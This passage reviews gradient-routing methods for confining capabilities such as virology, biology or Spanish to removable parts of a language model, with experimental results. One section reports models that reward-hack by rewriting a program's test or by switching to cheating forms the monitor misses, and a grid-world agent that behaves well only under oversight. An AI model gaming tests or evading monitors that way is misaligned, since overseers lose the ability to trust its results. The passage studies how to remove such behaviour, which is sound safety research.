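Backpropagation normally sends the error back through every connection that contributed to the output. Gradient routing multiplies these signals by weights that depend on the training example. If $v$ is a node in the network's computation and the nodes $u$ read its output, the modified gradient is

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

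The trainer sets the weights $\alpha$ for each kind of example. Setting them all to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting a weight to 0 blocks the gradient. The weights don't affect the forward pass, so all the modules still contribute to the answer.

In this invented example, a network adds the outputs of two modules. The target for a chemistry text is 4 and each module outputs 1, so the error is 2. Both modules get the same gradient, so ordinary training raises each output to 2. If the trainer blocks the gradient to module 1, its output stays at 1 while module 2's rises to 3. Removing module 2 then leaves an output of 1, which is what module 1 produced before any training on chemistry. After ordinary training, the same removal would leave 2.

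The mask can enforce divisions that a network would not otherwise learn. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Without routing, a code learned from only five of the digits also works well for the other five, because digits share many strokes. The split also relied on a penalty on the magnitude of the numbers in the code.

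### Expand, Route, Ablate

To remove a capability from a language model, Cloud and colleagues use three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons with random weights to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the whole network from scratch. On selected tokens in the labelled texts, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, possibly to below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
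3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on the other texts to repair the disturbance.

They tested this on a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories. They wanted to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up about a fifth of the collection. In some runs they labelled only a fraction of these stories and treated the unlabelled ones as text to keep.

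Data filtering, the natural baseline, discards the labelled stories and trains a new model on the rest. When every story was labelled, the filtered model was the most resistant to retraining on 64 forest stories. When labels were incomplete, the Expand, Route, Ablate method raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, both before and after this retraining. It also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

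They then routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, first after they removed those neurons and then after 32 steps of repair on web text followed by 20 steps of retraining on virology.

| Stage | Virology text | Virology text without the 20 tokens | Ordinary web text |
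|---|---|---|---|
| After removal | 1.69 | 1.64 | 1.94 |
| After repair and retraining | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Removing these neurons alone did more harm to ordinary text than to virology, so by the selectivity rule they were not a separate module. Virology suffered more only after the repair, and that comparison was uneven because the repair used varied web text while the retraining used only two virology documents. When the team later retrained on the normal training mixture instead, loss on ordinary text returned almost to its original value, while loss on virology stayed about 0.1 nats higher. The effect is therefore real but small, and it extends beyond the routed tokens, since excluding them hardly changes the figures.

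The paper describes the method as sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask weights. In discussion after publication, one of the researchers estimated a roughly 40 per cent chance that a change of configuration would make localisation much more stable, with fewer drawbacks, and saw no point in scaling up without such a change. The team had also tried, without success, to apply the three steps to already trained models.

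### Two behaviours and few labels

Cloud and colleagues also used a gated network to control an agent that moves around a grid of 25 squares. One square holds a diamond and another a ghost, and the agent should reach the diamond. In some episodes but not others, the trainer can identify which square the agent reached. The agent's input includes whether each of the two squares is under oversight, so the agent could behave well only where the trainer can check.

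The network has two experts, one for each square, and a gate. When the trainer can see which square the agent reached, only that square's expert learns from the episode, and the gate learns to select that expert. In all other episodes, the whole network trains normally on a reward for reaching either square. After training, the researchers use only the expert for the diamond square.

With 5 per cent oversight, this method worked about as well as the alternatives with six times as much. An agent trained on the available rewards alone learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek nearby ones elsewhere. An agent trained only on the labelled episodes failed to learn. The experiment shows what labels can add to a gated network, but in a very simple setting. The method also requires one expert to act coherently without the other, and Cloud and colleagues do not expect this to be possible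 in general.

### Absorption

In these experiments, the network also came to depend on the designated module for unlabelled examples, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They argue that labelled examples create useful features in the module, which then reduce the error on similar unlabelled examples, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same features.

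In the invented chemistry example, module 1 outputs 1 and module 2 outputs 3 after training on labelled texts. On an unlabelled chemistry text with the same target of 4, both modules run and their outputs sum to 4. The error is zero, so module 1 learns nothing about chemistry even though no mask protects it. If only module 1 had run, the error would have been 3, and module 1 would have learned the chemistry.

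DEMix, an earlier method that gives each domain its own expert, works in this second way. Cloud and colleagues tested a version with one expert for labelled forest stories and one for everything else. Whenever some forest stories were unlabelled, removing the forest expert lowered the loss on forest stories. The other expert predicted them better because it had trained on the unlabelled forest stories and on a much larger collection of other text.

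Absorption can also extend beyond the category the trainer intended. In a 303-million-parameter model, the researchers routed the token "California" to a single dimension of the hidden state. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

### Selective gradient masking

The original masks block gradients at a layer's activations. This also cuts off the signal to everything earlier in the computation, so it distorts learning outside the designated region. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead compute all the gradients normally and then set those of the protected weights to zero. They sort the training data into three groups:

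| Training data | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target domain | Whole network | Designated part only |
| Labelled as other text | Designated part switched off | The rest only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

The second row matters for ablation, because the model practises working without the part that the trainer will remove.

In the first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. The designated part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. They withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories and measured how much Spanish the rest of the network learned. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the model without its designated part predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on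 English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage, which is the ratio of the second token count to the first, was therefore 0.7 per cent. It stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models when model size ranged from 8 to 64 million parameters.

These leakage figures may be too low. Elsewhere in the study, Shilov and colleagues adjusted each model's output probabilities before measuring the loss, because ablation can make relevant words artificially improbable. They did not do so when measuring leakage, so some of the loss on Spanish may come from miscalibrated probabilities rather than missing knowledge. Two languages are also easier to separate than two subjects in one language.

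Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly by passing test stories through a trained model without any mask. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced larger gradients in the designated part than in the rest, and English did the reverse. This supports the claim that unlabelled examples mostly train the designated part. But the other weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, which is weaker support for the claim that they have little left to learn from Spanish. They suggest that the direction of these gradients may matter more than their size.

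A second test trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using topic labels from an automatic classifier. The topic to be removed was biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. One comparison model was trained without the biology articles, and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high penalty on biology means the removal succeeded.

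| Method | Biology (%) | Related subjects (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild filtering | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filtering | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The negative values arise because the filtered models spent more of a fixed training budget on general topics. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than strict filtering and kept more knowledge of related subjects, though it still removed much more of the latter than mild filtering did. The original form of gradient routing used compute far less efficiently, and its final losses roughly matched those the mildly filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through training.

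The removed knowledge was also hard to restore by retraining. When retrained on a mixture of biology and other text, the masked model took 350 steps to match the ordinary model's biology loss, the same as the strictly filtered model. A model treated with RMU, which corrupts a finished model's internal representations of unwanted text, took only 50.

The designated part barely functioned as a biology module, though. Even before removal, the masked model had a compute penalty of 85 per cent on biology, because so few weights were allowed to learn from biology articles. When the researchers enlarged the designated part and let biology articles also update some shared weights, the penalty fell to 30 per cent with the part in place and rose to 88 per cent without it. A good score after removal does not distinguish the two versions, but the enlarged one has a better claim to contain a biology module,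 while the default comes closer to not learning the subject.

### Several modules and half the labels

Roland and colleagues built models that are meant to work both with and without each module. Their method, GRAM, adds a small feed-forward module for each labelled domain to every layer of an ordinary Transformer. It has no learned gate. Text from a labelled domain runs through the shared core and that domain's module. Training on this text always updates the module, and updates the core with a probability the trainer sets.

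That probability controls how much the modules share with the core. The researchers score a model by how much training an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, with 1 being the ordinary model's full training run. On children's stories sorted by topic, raising the probability from 0 to 1 increased the score from 0.90 to 0.97 in general, from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was switched on, and from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose module was switched off. The last increase occurred because the labelled text had improved the core, and switching off the module could not undo that.

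Scores for removed topics never approach zero because much of predicting any text depends on general knowledge of language. On the same stories, a model that had never trained on a topic still scored 0.78 on it.

The most relevant test used a 400-million-parameter model and labels for only half of the data. The four domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. On unlabelled text, the core and all the modules ran and learned together. With the modules removed, the score on the four domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on filtered data. General performance was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for the model trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption, but say that nobody has yet confirmed this directly.

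In tests on fully labelled data, with models of up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. Its modules also worked together, even though each training step on labelled data activated at most one of them. Separation therefore doesn't require modules to work only alone, as they do in Rossigneux and Haroun's image classifiers.

### When the labels miss some of the behaviour

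Randomly missing labels are a mild test, since the labelled and unlabelled examples are otherwise alike. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested systematic gaps. They trained language models with flawed rewards that a model could also earn by cheating, and used a monitor that recognised only some forms of cheating. Flagged answers updated only a removable set of added neurons, while unflagged answers updated both that set and a second set that the researchers kept.

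In one toy task, a model with 135 million parameters answered simple questions and earned a bonus for using words such as "actually" and "indeed" when the question was about colour. The monitor did not flag "indeed", and when flagged answers were penalised, the model learned to use "indeed" every time. With routing, removing the designated neurons also eliminated the unflagged forms of cheating, in this task and five others. Absorption would explain this, but routing was not the only influence, because the researchers also penalised flagged answers while training the model without the removable neurons.

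The result with an 8-billion-parameter model is more impressive as engineering but provides less evidence about absorption. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles by filling in a short program, and could cheat by rewriting the program's test. When training penalised the one form of cheating that the monitor detected, the model learned to cheat in another way on about 26 per cent of attempts. With routing, the model used the detectable form on up to 38 per cent of attempts before the removable neurons were removed, and almost never cheated in any form afterwards. But the undetectable forms never emerged during routed training, so the removable neurons had no unlabelled cheating to absorb.

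### Moving knowledge into new experts

None of the language models trained from scratch in these studies has a learned gate. Jin and colleagues work with existing large mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, they find the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text, copy them as new experts, and scale down the originals. In further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, while general text changes only the original ones, with the new experts excluded from selection. The gate is trained on both kinds of text, and two extra losses direct hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them. The original experts gradually lose their knowledge of the hazardous subject because nothing in training maintains it.

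The knowledge does not fade completely from the original experts, and some of it is in components that the procedure never updates, such as attention. Jin and colleagues therefore apply a light form of RMU after removing the new experts. Even deliberately assigned experts do not hold the whole function, which fits Smithline and Mascioli's finding that attention can take over part of the experts' work.

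Over 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the new method's score on a test of hazardous biological knowledge rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent, while the score for RMU alone rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent. The comparison is biased towards the new method because the researchers put the removable experts back for the fine-tuning and took them out again afterwards. It doesn't show how well the public version would resist fine-tuning by someone without those experts.

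### One expert per domain

The simplest way to use full labels is to train a separate expert on each domain. In DEMix, text from one domain never updates another domain's expert, and disabling an expert approximates a model that was not trained on that expert's domain. Only the experts are separated this way, because text from every domain updates the weights that the experts share.

Strict separation hurts performance when the domains differ greatly in size. Roland and colleagues tested DEMix on the stories sorted by topic, which were split into four small topics and one large remainder. DEMix scored 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep, while GRAM scored 0.94 and 0.95. They attribute DEMix's low scores to the lack of a shared core, so the expert for a small topic has to learn basic language from very little text. Dai and colleagues gave a similar reason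 for adding shared experts to ordinary mixture-of-experts models.

FlexOlmo and BTX also depend on predefined domains and on labels for the whole corpus. Partial labels reduce the amount of labelling, but someone still has to name the function before training and decide where to put it.

### What chosen labels leave out

The practical case for a small number of labels is strong. With half of the labels missing, GRAM removed four subjects more thoroughly than filtering did and lost little general performance. Training without labels has produced nothing comparable in a language model. Only one of the six groups in Command A+ was robustly selective, and nobody has published the removal test for EMO. A developer who wants to be able to remove virology already knows what to label, so they have little reason to wait for a virology module to emerge.

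This success is much less useful for understanding how networks divide work. Gradient routing separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 almost completely, even though 0 to 4 is not a natural category. Cleanly separating virology therefore does not show that it is a natural unit of the network's computation. The difficulty and side effects of separation may be more informative. Separating the digits required an extra penalty, and removing biology from the Wikipedia model also removed much of medicine and chemistry, as one would expect if these subjects share knowledge.

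Labels also add structure only for functions that someone has already thought to name, however many labels there are. GRAM's core handles all text outside the four domains as one undivided block. If Lasy and colleagues are right that an ordinary expert combines several unrelated categories, labeling text by school subject would never reveal those combinations. Roland and colleagues went up to 20 story topics without losing the separation, but they took all 20 from a list that came with the dataset.

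Networks with assigned roles could still help the search for emergent roles by serving as the positive control that the Command A+ ablations lacked. Researchers could mask the added experts in one of Jin and colleagues' models, before the final clean-up, to test whether the one-third rule detects a module that the trainers put there on purpose. If it did not, the five failures in Command A+ would be weaker evidence about that model than they seem.
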